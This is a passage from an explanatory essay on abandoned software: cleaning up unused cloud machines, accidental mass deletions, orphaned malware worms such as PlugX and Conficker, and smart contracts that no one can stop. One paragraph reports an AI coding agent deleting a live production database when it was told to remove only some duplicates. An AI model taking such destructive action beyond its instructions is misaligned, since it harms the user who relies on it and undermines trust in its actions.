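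Pleco and iCSI both need a program inside every machine. A company can install one on its own machines, but privacy generally prevents a public cloud provider from looking inside its customers' machines. Microsoft's records of Azure machines in *Coach*, for example, cover processor, memory, network and storage use, but not which programs were running.

Both methods look for unused machines, but an abandoned program may still have users. Several months after the tide job's operator died, iCSI would probably classify its server as inactive, even though followers would still be reading the tide times. Nobody would be logging in, and a script that checks every four hours would almost certainly miss a job that takes a few seconds.

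### Google's search for unattended projects

Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a tool that handles low use and missing owners differently. The tool examines projects, the containers in which customers keep the resources for one piece of work. It suggests deleting a project that people barely use. If a project is busy but its owners have all left the company or been inactive there for 90 days, the tool suggests finding a new owner, which is what Yapperbot needed.

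By default, the tool looks at 30 days of activity, including network traffic, requests to Google's services, running machines and storage. In an organisation with more than 50 projects, it ranks them and treats the lowest tenth as unattended. It recommends deleting a project only if its OAuth tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf, have not been used for 180 days.

A fixed cutoff at the lowest tenth is crude. If 30 percent of a company's projects are unused, the tool can flag at most a third of them at once. Even if every project is in use, some will rank in the lowest tenth. An organisation with quarterly work can lengthen the 30-day window to as much as a year.

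Google first looked for unattended projects among its own. *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021) describes how staff quickly found unattended projects but had trouble telling them apart from intentionally inactive ones, such as a project that only held a token. Google used a prototype to clean up many of its own projects, but Melnyk and Inamov don't report how many or give an error rate.

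A security officer at Decathlon, a French sports retailer, said the company had deleted its first 775 projects "and no one complained!" This is encouraging, but the quote comes from a product announcement. Someone who needed one of the projects once a year might have complained later, after Google's 30-day period for restoring a deleted project had ended.

### Why companies stop a machine before deleting it

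Even a fairly accurate test for unused machines can produce a dangerous list, because some machines on it may still be in use. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and 300 are unused, close to the share Koomey and Taylor found. If the test catches 90 percent of the unused machines and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it will list 340 machines, 70 of which are in use.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
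|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| In use | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

About one in five flagged machines is in use, even with an error rate of only 10 percent, because machines in use outnumber unused ones by more than two to one. If an unused machine costs $600 a year and losing a working one costs $5,000, deleting all 340 flagged machines at once would save $162,000 in the first year from the 270 unused ones and cause $350,000 of damage from the 70 in use.

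The company can do much better by sending a warning first. Say the owners of 50 of the 70 working machines reply that they need them. The company then stops the other 20, along with the unused machines, and within a week people who depend on 17 of the 20 complain. It switches those 17 back on and waits another month, and in that time someone who produces a monthly report discovers that their machine is off. The company then deletes the machines still on its list, including two working ones, so the damage is $10,000 instead of $350,000.

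These response rates are invented, but the order makes sense whatever the real ones are. A mistaken warning takes a minute of the recipient's time, a mistaken stop interrupts someone's work until the machine is back on, and a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Each step also identifies some machines that are still in use, so fewer of them reach the next, more harmful step. Stopping machines is still necessary because some owners ignore warnings and others have left.

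Microsoft's engineers had no good list of which servers existed or who owned them, so they switched servers off and waited for someone to complain, a method they called a "scream test". According to Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* (2025), they expected to find a few unused machines, but about 15 percent were unused.

By 2015 Microsoft had a gentler procedure, with stages that usually lasted a week each. In the first week, anyone logging in to a little-used server saw a message asking them to contact the IT department. In the second, the server restarted every four hours. In the third, staff disabled everything the server did, and in the fourth, they asked for permission to remove it. They could reverse a stage quickly by moving the server to a different group. They also kept a list of exceptions for servers meant to be idle, such as those reserved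 for disasters.

The team put 15,000 servers through this process in seven months and got a response for 98 percent within 30 days, which left about 300 that nobody had claimed. A reply didn't necessarily mean the server was needed, since it could lead to a smaller machine or removal.

### A fall from 34 to 8 percent

Koomey and Taylor's study suggests that a company can remove most of its comatose servers once its managers know about them. Four of the five original facilities shared data for both 2014 and a later year. At those four, the share of servers that were comatose was 34 percent in 2014 and 8 percent in the later year, after managers had seen the first results.

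Koomey and Taylor attribute the fall to the managers' response to the data. They are probably right, though they had no comparison group of managers who had not seen such data. The fifth facility, with about 1,000 servers, did not release its 2015 data and may have done worse. Some of the other four had added servers, which lowers the percentage even if no servers are removed, but the four facilities' total number of servers would have had to more than quadruple for that alone to explain the fall.

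The test in the worked example is much less useful after such a cleanup. If only 80 of 1,000 machines are unused, the test catches 72 of them and wrongly flags 92 of the other 920, so more than half of the flagged machines are in use. A company that repeats the search therefore has even more reason to go through the stages. Microsoft now reviews its machines about every six months. These reviews should be easier than the original search because Microsoft has since recorded who owns each machine.

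### Cleanups that deleted live data

Tinybird, a company that runs large databases, stored them as files in Amazon's cloud. Copies of a database could share files, and the software recorded which copies needed each file so that it could delete files no copy needed. But the record sometimes still listed a copy after Tinybird had removed it, so the software kept files that no remaining copy needed. *Hunting orphan objects* (Tinybird, 2026) reports that several petabytes of these files had built up, and that removing them cut the company's storage bill by about 45 percent.

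Tinybird's cleanup program listed the files in use and deleted the rest. In some runs, the program timed out while making the list but gave no error, and the next stage used the incomplete list. For example, if 900 of 1,000 files were in use and the program stopped after listing 800, it would delete 200 files, including 100 that were in use.

Nobody noticed the mistaken deletion until the databases tried to read the missing files. Tinybird had backups, but their file names were unrelated to those of the deleted files, so staff had to match them using several sets of records. They eventually recovered everything. Making the files inaccessible for a waiting period before deleting them would have exposed the mistake while it was still easy to undo.

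In 2022, Atlassian, which makes workplace software, accidentally deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes while trying to remove an old app from customers' sites (Atlassian, 2022). One team had given another the identifiers of entire sites instead of the app's, and the deletion program accepted either kind without a warning. A first run on 30 sites had gone well only because its list had the correct identifiers. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, though none lost more than five minutes of data. That November, Atlassian announced that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it.

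Deleted data can't always be recovered. In December 2021, a backup program on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted about 34 million files over two days. The program included a command meant to delete old log files, according to a letter from the supplier, Hewlett Packard, quoted by The Stack. The deletion affected 14 research groups, and the university couldn't restore four groups' files from backup.

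AI agents now do some of this work, and they can make the same kind of mistake. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev recounts telling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to delete only some newly created duplicates from his cloud account. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent then deleted the live website, including a database with years of course data, according to Fortune (2026).

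### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a resource, even correctly, doesn't remove references to it from other people's programs. Amazon's S3 storage service keeps customers' files in named containers called buckets. When a customer deletes a bucket, anyone can normally register its name.

From November 2024, the security company watchTowr looked for deleted buckets that documents or software still referred to, and registered about 150 of their names. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports that the buckets received more than eight million requests for files in two months, from networks including those of governments, armed forces, banks and universities. Many of the requests were for software updates or whole programs. Some came from computers running an old version of Linux, apparently still checking for updates to an antivirus product.

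That is an average of almost 900 requests per bucket per day, but the buckets weren't typical, because watchTowr had looked for names linked to governments, large companies and widely used software. A few busy buckets may also account for much of the total. The total doesn't show how many machines sent the requests, since one machine can request the same missing file every day for years.

Amazon told The Record that customers had deleted about 150 storage buckets that outside applications still referred to, and that it had blocked anyone from registering those names again (*Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*). Since March 2026, customers have been able to create buckets whose names stay reserved for them after deletion. Existing buckets can't switch to such a name, so an owner who wants this protection has to copy the files to a new bucket and update every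 reference.

AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* advises keeping the old bucket until requests stop, and then for a further period, such as 14 days. It describes keeping the empty bucket indefinitely as the safest choice, because nobody else can then take the name. The company would also have to record why it is keeping the bucket, or its next cleanup might delete it.

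## Cleaning up worms whose operators have gone

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so most of its copies run on machines whose owners never chose to install it. Removing an abandoned worm means changing thousands of other people's computers, whereas a company that cleans up its cloud account is deleting its own property.

### Why worms outlast other programs

The tide job stopped because a bank closed its operator's account. A worm's operator doesn't pay for the machines the worm runs on. The victims supply the computers, electricity and internet connections, and they keep paying for them for their own reasons. A worm that spreads on USB drives also doesn't need a login to anyone's service. It may need a control server to receive new instructions, but it can keep spreading without one.

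Owners do remove copies, by cleaning a computer or throwing it away, but by then the worm may have copied itself elsewhere. The earlier survival formula described a single program, so a worm needs an extra term for new copies:

N(t) = N(0) × exp((b − d) × t)

Here N(t) is the number of infected computers after t years, b is the number of other computers each one infects per year, and d is the yearly rate at which copies disappear. Suppose a worm is on 100,000 computers and d is 1, so a copy lasts a year on average. If the worm can't spread, about five copies are left after ten years. If each copy infects 0.9 other computers a year, about 37,000 are left, nearly all of them on computers that didn't have the worm at the start. This effect of spreading is one reason researchers test whether AI agents can copy themselves.

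These rates are invented, and real ones change as a worm runs out of computers to infect. But the formula shows why a single cleanup can achieve less than it seems. At these rates, the number of copies falls by a tenth in about a year anyway, so removing a tenth at once only puts the decline about a year ahead. Raising d permanently from 1 to 1.2, perhaps because more owners install antivirus software, would leave about 5,000 copies after ten years instead of 37,000.

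### The PlugX worm

PlugX is a program that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. Hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop one version. A variant from 2020 was a worm that spread on USB drives. If someone opened an infected drive, the worm copied itself to their computer and from there to other drives plugged into it, so it could reach computers that had no internet connection.

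Infected computers that were online contacted a fixed internet address for orders. By September 2023 the operators had left that address unused, and the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024), who worked at Sekoia, describe in *Unplugging PlugX* how the company turned the address into a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive the messages infected machines send to their former controller.

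Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. In six months the sinkhole received messages from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted it on any one day.

The number of addresses can be lower or higher than the number of infected computers. Fifty infected computers in an office may share one address, while a laptop at home may appear as 26 addresses in six months if the internet provider gives it a new one every week. Sekoia's two totals could even be consistent with no new infections, because 100,000 addresses that all changed about once a week would add up to roughly 2.5 million in six months. The daily figure is probably the better guide to the worm's size, though it leaves out computers that were switched off or offline. Sekoia later told The Hacker News (2024) that PlugX had affected several million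 victims, which the count of addresses doesn't establish.

It isn't publicly known why Mustang Panda gave up the address. The group may have discarded the worm, forgotten about it or lost the address by mistake. SecurityWeek reported that the operators no longer controlled the infected computers, but the group was still active.

### Sekoia's dilemma

Doing nothing was risky. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who took over the address or could intercept messages sent to it could send orders to the infected computers. Sekoia could prevent a takeover by keeping the address, but it could not prevent interception.

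Sekoia could also have used the address to remove the worm, because PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. The sinkhole would have needed to send each infected computer only one reply, the same for all of them. But the command left the worm on USB drives, so it could reinfect a cleaned computer when the owner opened an infected drive.

The alternative was to send each computer a small cleaning program, which would also clean any infected drive plugged in at the time. To clean a drive, the program had to move the owner's files back to their normal place and delete files that the worm had collected on the drive. Aimé and Meslay called this method "very intrusive". A mistake could have destroyed someone's only copy of a document. Neither method could reach an unplugged drive or a computer on an offline network.

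A company that suspects one of its own servers is unused can switch it off and wait for complaints before deleting anything. Sekoia couldn't do this because it didn't know who owned most of the infected computers, and the owners wouldn't have known where to complain. Both cleanup methods also meant running commands on other people's computers without permission, which can be illegal even when done to help. Sekoia left the decision to national authorities and offered each country a way to clean up its own networks.

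### The French operation

The Paris prosecutor's office announced that a cleanup had begun on 18 July 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, offered Sekoia's method to other countries. The cleanup initially helped only about a hundred victims, in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that Sekoia spent a week building a website where officials could select the networks they wanted to clean. When an infected computer on one of those networks next contacted the sinkhole, it received the means to remove the worm. The campaign mostly used the self-deletion command because it was less intrusive. Of the 34 countries that asked for Sekoia's records of infected addresses, 22 were interested in removing the worm remotely and ten went ahead.

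The sinkhole sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address. Neither number is a count of the computers Sekoia cleaned, because some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them and some computers may have been reinfected from a drive. The 5,539 addresses are equal to about 6 percent of the number that contacted the sinkhole on a typical day. In a December 2024 report quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia called the small number unsurprising, because the participating countries were not the most infected and some had selected only a few networks.

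A country could also use Sekoia's records to warn owners without touching their computers. This avoids the legal problem, but someone has to work out who was using each address, and the owner then has to act on the warning.

### The American warrants

In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania to delete the PlugX worm, the first in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks. It had first tested the commands and found that they did not interfere with a computer's normal functions or collect the contents of its files.

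Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) gives the FBI's figure of at least 45,000 US IP addresses that had exchanged messages with the control server since September 2023. The FBI cleaned less than a tenth as many machines. But the addresses were collected over many months, and some computers probably appear under several of them, so the FBI may have cleaned a larger share of the infected computers than the comparison suggests.

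An American judge can usually authorise searches only within the judge's own district, which would make a worm that has spread across the country very hard to deal with. An FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice quotes an exception, Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers in other districts. One part of the rule covers hacking investigations in which the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

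The rule allows investigators to search computers and to "seize or copy" information on them, but the quoted passage doesn't mention deleting anything. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked for a "search and seizure warrant" against PlugX, which suggests that the government treated deletion as a form of seizure.

The FBI had used this power before. In April 2021, it asked to uninstall web shells from privately owned Microsoft Exchange email servers, and the warrant papers relied on the same rule (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021). Web shells are small programs that give intruders control of a server. By the time of the PlugX operation, such removals had become common practice, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

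The FBI did not tell owners in advance, arguing that the hackers might have found out and made changes. The worm's operators had left, but Mustang Panda was still active, and a government-backed group might have been able to intercept messages to the old address. The FBI told owners afterwards through their internet providers.

Owners therefore had no chance to refuse or to make a backup first, though most didn't know they had the worm and few would have wanted to keep it. The case for deleting it without asking is strong when the command removes only the worm, but weaker for a program that also rearranges the files on someone's USB drive. A warrant at least means that a judge has considered the plan, though the assurance that the commands were harmless is based on the FBI's own tests.

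Deleting the worm also did not prevent reinfection. The Department of Justice advised owners to use antivirus software and install security updates, but could not make them do so.

### Conficker

Defenders took control of the addresses used by Conficker, an older and much larger worm, but left its removal to the owners of infected machines. Conficker appeared in 2008 and infected as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw around the time the worm was discovered, but the worm kept spreading.

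Elektor Magazine's *Abandoned Zombies Haunt the Net* describes how Microsoft, ICANN and others formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the Conficker worm. The worm's operators had used infected computers in 2009 to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. The group cut the operators off by taking control of the domain names that infected computers checked for commands. In eWEEK's *Conficker*, a researcher said that the operators had apparently done nothing for 12 months. Nearly 6.5 million computers still had the worm.

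The sinkholes record the addresses of computers that contact them, but they send no commands back. Conficker has therefore shrunk only as owners have cleaned, updated or replaced their computers. Senki's *Conficker Working Group* put the number of infected systems at over seven million in late October 2009. By about 2015 it was nearly a million, according to Elektor Magazine. If the figures are comparable, the number halved about every two years. The decline probably slowed later, because the computers still infected were increasingly ones that nobody maintained.

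More recent figures are hard to interpret. The latest dated one is from the security company Trend Micro, which counted over 2.5 million infections in 2017. This is much higher than the 2015 figure, possibly because Trend Micro apparently added up infections over a year, and one computer can catch the worm more than once. An undated page by DomainTools, a company that tracks domain names, reports more than 700,000 infected addresses regularly calling in. Neither figure shows how many computers have Conficker in 2026.

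Sekoia's method could have removed many copies of PlugX within months if more countries had used it. The Conficker Working Group avoided the risk of damaging anyone's computer, but someone has to keep control of the worm's domain names for as long as infected computers try to contact them. Defenders still use sinkholes on a large scale. Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation that helped found the Conficker group, has since redirected nearly 3 million devices infected with a program called Badbox to its own servers, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

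### A worm that came back

Retadup, another worm that spreads on USB drives, shows what can happen when someone else gets a worm's old domain names. French police disrupted it in August 2019. The operation cleaned 850,000 computers, according to the Russian news report *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (Antipov, 2026).

Around 2024, someone began registering the domain names that Retadup had used for its control servers. Copies of the worm that had survived the cleanup could then receive commands again, and the new controller used them to install other criminals' programs. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky blocked the revived worm on about 15,000 systems, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. It isn't known whether the new controller is the worm's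 original author.

The 2019 cleanup was far larger than either PlugX operation, and it still left enough copies for someone to use five years later. Registering the old domain names and keeping them would have cost very little compared with cleaning 850,000 computers. But somebody has to renew them every year, long after the people who ran the operation have moved on to other work.

Some malicious programs have no central address for defenders to take over. Sality, which began as a virus in 2003, passed orders directly between infected computers, and its operator was still using it in 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the security company CrowdStrike worked with American and European authorities in August 2026 to cut the infected computers off from one another and from the operator. CrowdStrike called it the most complex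 takeover of its kind it had carried out.

The operation cut off more than 15,000 computers that still had Sality. They can no longer receive orders, but the operation did not remove the program. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national security teams to find and notify the owners.

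## Why some smart contracts cannot be stopped

People who choose to take part in running a blockchain run every smart contract on it, including those whose developers have died. A worm, by contrast, lasts because its victims unknowingly pay for the machines it runs on. Deleting a worm cleans one computer, but a participant who deletes their own copy of a contract doesn't weaken the contract, because the rest of the network keeps running it.

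### How a contract runs

The best-documented cases come from Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015. Thousands of computers called full nodes each store every contract's code and current data, such as its balance. When a user calls a contract by sending it a transaction, every full node runs the same code on the same data and checks that it gets the same result.

If a node's owner erases a contract from it, the node can no longer check transactions that involve the contract and falls out of sync with the other nodes. Stopping the contract everywhere would require a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that takes effect only for those who install the new software. Ethereum's users accepted one after the theft from The DAO in 2016, but not after the Parity wallet freeze in 2017.

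The caller's fee for the computation is called gas. Each step uses a set number of units of gas, and the price per unit rises when the network is busy. A gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency, so a call that uses 50,000 units at 2 gwei each costs 0.0001 ether, or 30 cents if an ether is worth $3,000. If the caller hasn't allowed enough gas, the nodes stop the call and undo its changes, but the caller still pays for the work, so a badly written contract can't keep the network busy forever.

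The developer pays a fee, called gas, once to put the contract on the blockchain and never has to renew anything. Unlike the tide job, a simple contract needs only the network and a caller with enough ether to pay the gas for the call.

A smart contract does nothing by itself. Ethereum has no built-in scheduler, so a contract can't post tide times at seven every morning unless a person or another program sends it a transaction each morning and pays the fee. That program could be an AI agent that holds a cryptocurrency key. If nobody calls the contract for ten years and then someone does, it should run as it did before, as long as the network still exists and hasn't changed a rule the code relies on.

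### One contract after its developer's death

In another invented case, a developer writes a contract that makes loans. Savers pay in digital dollars, which are tokens worth about a dollar each. A borrower deposits ether as security and can borrow up to two-thirds of its value. If the ether's value falls too low to cover the loan safely, anyone can call the contract to sell the ether, repay the savers and collect a $10 reward. The developer puts up a website with a button for each function, and then dies.

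The next day, borrowers can still repay their loans and savers can withdraw any money that isn't out on loan. The website disappears when its domain name or hosting lapses. People with some technical knowledge can call the contract directly or put up a copy of the site, but a saver who only used the website may think the money is gone.

The contract also needs the price of ether, which it reads from a second contract called a price feed. It can't look the price up on the web, because nodes that checked at different moments might get different answers. A company updates the price feed by sending it transactions. The company has to pay gas for every update, and may stop if nobody pays for the service.

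If the updates stop, the last price stays in the feed. Suppose the feed is stuck at $3,000 for one ether and the market price then falls to $1,500. Someone can deposit one ether, borrow $2,000 against it and never repay the loan, which costs the savers $500. Quoine's exchange had a related problem when its Quoter Program stopped and the other programs kept trading without its orders.

The developer could have prevented this by making the contract reject any price more than an hour old. If the price feed stopped, the contract would stop making new loans, but it would also stop the sales that protect savers when existing loans go bad. She had to choose between these risks in advance, and nobody can change her choice after her death.

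The $10 reward can fail too. When a call costs 30 cents, strangers will probably run programs that watch for bad loans and compete to sell the security. If the network becomes so busy that a call costs $15, they would lose money on each one, so they stop calling and bad loans pile up, even though the code is working exactly as she wrote it.

### Who can change a contract

Many developers keep some control through an admin key, a secret key whose holder can pause, change or empty the contract, depending on what the code allows. Four common contract designs behave very differently while their operators are present, but much more alike once the operators have gone.

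| Design | Operators present | Operators gone |
|---|---|---|
| No admin key | Nobody can pause or repair it | Nothing changes |
| One admin key | One person can act at once, and so can a thief who gets the key | It stays as the holder left it, unless someone finds the key |
| Key shared among several people | A set number of them must agree | It stays as they left it once too few holders remain |
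| Replaceable code | Whoever controls replacements can fix a fault or install an entirely different program | The last version keeps running |

With replaceable code, users call a small contract whose own code never changes. This contract stores the address of a second contract, which contains the working code, and forwards each call there. To install a new version, the operator puts the new code on the blockchain and updates the stored address. Someone still holds the right to do this, whether through a single key, a shared key or a vote, so this design can lose its operators in the same ways as the others.

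Sharing a key protects a contract against the early death of one holder but makes loss of control more likely in the long run. Suppose five people each hold a part and any three can act together. If each has an 80 percent chance of still being available after some years, the group has about a 94 percent chance of being able to act, compared with 80 percent for a single holder. When each person's chance falls to 20 percent, the group's is only about 6 percent. These figures assume that the holders become unavailable independently, but five employees of the same company may all leave at once when it closes.

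If the operator of a smart contract loses the only copy of its admin key, there may be nobody left who can stop it, because no hosting company can step in. It also matters whether the contract is running or paused when its operator dies. If the operator paused it to fix a fault and never restarted it, everyone's money may be locked in permanently. An heir who finds the key could restart the contract and perhaps also empty it.

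### Why self-destruct rarely deletes anything

Ethereum used to let contracts delete themselves. A developer could include an instruction called SELFDESTRUCT, which sent the contract's ether to a chosen address and erased its code and data. Since the network's Dencun upgrade in March 2024, a contract can delete itself only during the transaction that creates it. After that, the instruction still sends the ether but leaves the code and data in place.

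The rule change is called EIP-6780 (an EIP is a formal proposal to change Ethereum). The discussion page *EIP-6780* describes it as a step towards "statelessness", a plan to let nodes check transactions without storing everybody's data. Under that plan, one contract's records would be scattered among those of others, and a node couldn't identify which ones to delete. The change therefore made old contracts permanent for now, but new contracts could be exempted because a node can hold all their data in memory until the transaction ends.

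The change also stopped developers from deleting a contract and putting a different one at the same address. EVM Research's *EIP-6780 restricts SELFDESTRUCT to same-transaction contracts eliminating metamorphic contract patterns* treats this as a security gain, since a user who had checked the old code might have trusted the new code by mistake. One participant in the *EIP-6780* discussion objected that some developers had planned to upgrade their contracts this way, and that making the current version final could freeze the assets inside.

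An alternative Ethereum proposal, *EIP-4760*, would have raised the price of the instruction steeply over about four months before disabling it. The rationale was that many developers don't follow these discussions, but users of a busy contract would notice the higher cost and complain. Like a host's warning emails, this would have done little for a contract with no developer left to respond.

Older contracts will not regain the ability to erase their code. *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026), a proposal from May 2026 that has reached the review stage, would change only what happens when a contract deletes itself in the transaction that created it. Any ether the contract still holds at the end of that transaction currently disappears, and the proposal would preserve it.

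### Rent and expiry for stored data

A developer pays once for a contract that the nodes store indefinitely, so the data they hold tends to grow. Ethereum's developers have discussed two remedies for years, and either would have made contracts much more like rented servers.

Under storage rent, each contract would pay by size and time, and the nodes would remove it when its money ran out. An abandoned contract would then end much as the tide job did. But it's hard to say who should pay for a contract with 100,000 users, since each would rather someone else paid. Existing contracts also have no way to pay rent. And contracts call one another, so removing one for a small debt could break many others whose users had paid.

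The other remedy is expiry, which resembles the inactivity rules of companies such as GitHub. Nodes would drop data that nobody had used for a long time, perhaps a year, and its owner could restore it later by proving what it had contained. A contract with regular callers would survive without its developer. But someone who came back to their savings after ten years would need to find a person or company that had kept the old records, and the network would have to prevent people from restoring balances they had already spent.

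Ethereum has adopted neither. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, was still publishing proposals on the subject, including *The Future of Ethereum's State* by Wei Han Ng, Carlos Pérez and colleagues.

### How Tornado Cash works without its developers

Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its main pools in 2020, so those pools have no admin key. A user of the 1-ether pool deposits exactly one ether along with a code derived from a secret number. Later, the user proves to the contract that they know the secret number behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the contract pays one ether to a new address. An observer can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't directly match them. The more deposits the pool holds, the more people a withdrawal could belong to.

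A new address usually has no ether to pay for gas, and sending it some from the old address would reveal the connection. Users get around this by paying a relayer, as Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) explain in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. The relayer submits the withdrawal, pays the gas and keeps a fee. On a withdrawal of 1 ether, for example, a fee of 0.02 ether leaves the user with 0.98. If every relayer quit, users could still call the contract themselves, with less privacy.

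Tornado Cash's pools need no price feed, because a user who deposits one ether later withdraws one ether. Tornado Cash therefore depends much less on outside help than the hypothetical lending contract does, and is much harder to disrupt.

### What the sanctions changed

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Americans could no longer legally deal with it. The Treasury could not switch off the contracts, and they kept working.

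According to Cristodaro and colleagues, major wallet programs blocked the Tornado Cash website or showed warnings. Some companies that pass users' transactions to the network refused to handle Tornado Cash transactions, and well-known developers publicly distanced themselves from it. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) looked at mining pools, the groups that then assembled Ethereum's transactions into blocks. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other pool, stopped processing them. But other pools still accepted them, and a transaction needed only one pool to include it in a block.

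On the day of the announcement, 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether. Daily deposits then fell by about 83 percent, according to the same 2022 paper. Between 9 August and 1 October, 487 addresses still deposited about 47,000 ether, worth roughly $63 million.

Cristodaro and colleagues followed the contracts until June 2025 and report a larger fall, of more than 90 percent within a month, on Ethereum and on two other blockchains with their own copies of Tornado Cash. The 83 percent figure looks safer for Ethereum, because their figure for deposits before the sanctions may be too high, which would exaggerate the fall. They give an average of more than 3,800 Ethereum deposits a week before the sanctions, which would add up to over 500,000, but they count only 201,751 in the contracts' whole history.

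They also report that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether and lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months, with balances falling further after that. This is hard to reconcile with their own transaction counts. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits in each pool and multiplying by the pool's fixed amount gives a remaining balance of about 148,000 ether in June 2025. Either the pools once held far more than 200,000 ether or a lot of money later returned to them.

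Use fell a long way, and the sanctions are the obvious cause, since the drop came in the same week on all three blockchains. Cristodaro and colleagues had no similar unsanctioned service for comparison, and they couldn't see where users went instead. A mixer is also unusually easy to damage with sanctions, because each person who leaves shrinks the crowd that hides the others, which gives them a reason to leave too. A contract used for something other than hiding in a crowd might have kept more of its users.

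The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their summary, but their weekly figures show no clear recovery in the next three months.

### Whether anyone owns an unstoppable program

By then the Treasury had lost on appeal. Six Tornado Cash users had sued, arguing that the law behind the sanctions lets the government block property and that the contracts were nobody's property. The trial court sided with the Treasury. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the judge deferred to the Treasury's own definition of property and found that the group governing Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they brought it revenue.

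The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed this on 26 November 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court held that property must be something a person can own, and that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could exclude others from using them. The judges accepted that criminals, including North Korean hackers, might exploit the service. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) notes that the court thought the contracts fell outside even the Treasury's own definition of property.

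The decision depended on the developers having given up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses that the court distinguished these contracts from ones that an operator can still update or disconnect. The holder of a working admin key can shut others out of a contract, so the court's reasoning gives contracts with such keys little protection.

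A contract whose only admin key disappeared with its holder is hard to classify as controllable or uncontrollable. In practice nobody can control it, but that is impossible to prove because a copy of the key might turn up. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control deliberately and in public, which made the court's task easier than it would be with an ordinary abandoned contract.

The ruling did not protect the developers. US prosecutors had indicted two of them, and one, Roman Storm, went on trial in New York in 2025. The case against him was largely about the service he had helped to run around the pools, including its website. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, so prosecutors were free to try him on those again.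 In September he asked the judge to overturn the conviction, a decision that matters to other developers but can't affect the pools.

### How fixed code becomes riskier

Code that can't change may still become more dangerous to use. On 8 January 2026 an attacker took 8,535 ether, worth about $26.6 million, from Truebit, a project that checks the results of computations for Ethereum users. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that the flaw was apparently in a contract about five years old. Two security firms, CertiK and PeckShield, confirmed the theft, and PeckShield linked the attacker to an earlier, smaller theft, according to The Defiant's *Truebit Hack Wipes Out TRU in First Major Exploit of 2026* (2026).

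Truebit still had operators, who announced the theft the same day and contacted the police, but by then the ether was gone. If the code had not changed since it went onto the blockchain, the flaw had been there for five years, and a user could easily have taken those years without incident as a sign that the contract was safe.

Old code can become a better target, even if it hasn't changed, because the money in it grows or because searching it for flaws gets cheaper. Suppose examining a contract costs $50,000 in expert work and has a 1 percent chance of finding a usable flaw. The search is worthwhile only if the contract holds more than $5 million. If software cuts the cost to $500, that threshold falls to $50,000. DL News' *Truebit hit by $26m exploit as attackers increasingly target older DeFi protocols* describes the theft as part of a rise in attacks on older projects. One theft can't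 show why these attacks are rising, but FinanceFeeds (2026) points to automated tools that can already find such flaws, and reports calls for developers to retire outdated contracts more aggressively.

A contract can be retired only if someone can still pause it or its users can be persuaded to leave. Tornado Cash now faces this problem. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation have warned that BN254, a piece of mathematics that its withdrawal proofs rely on, "should now be treated as insecure". White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that they did not explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. One researcher separately wrote that there was a "material chance" that somebody could drain the pools with a forged proof.

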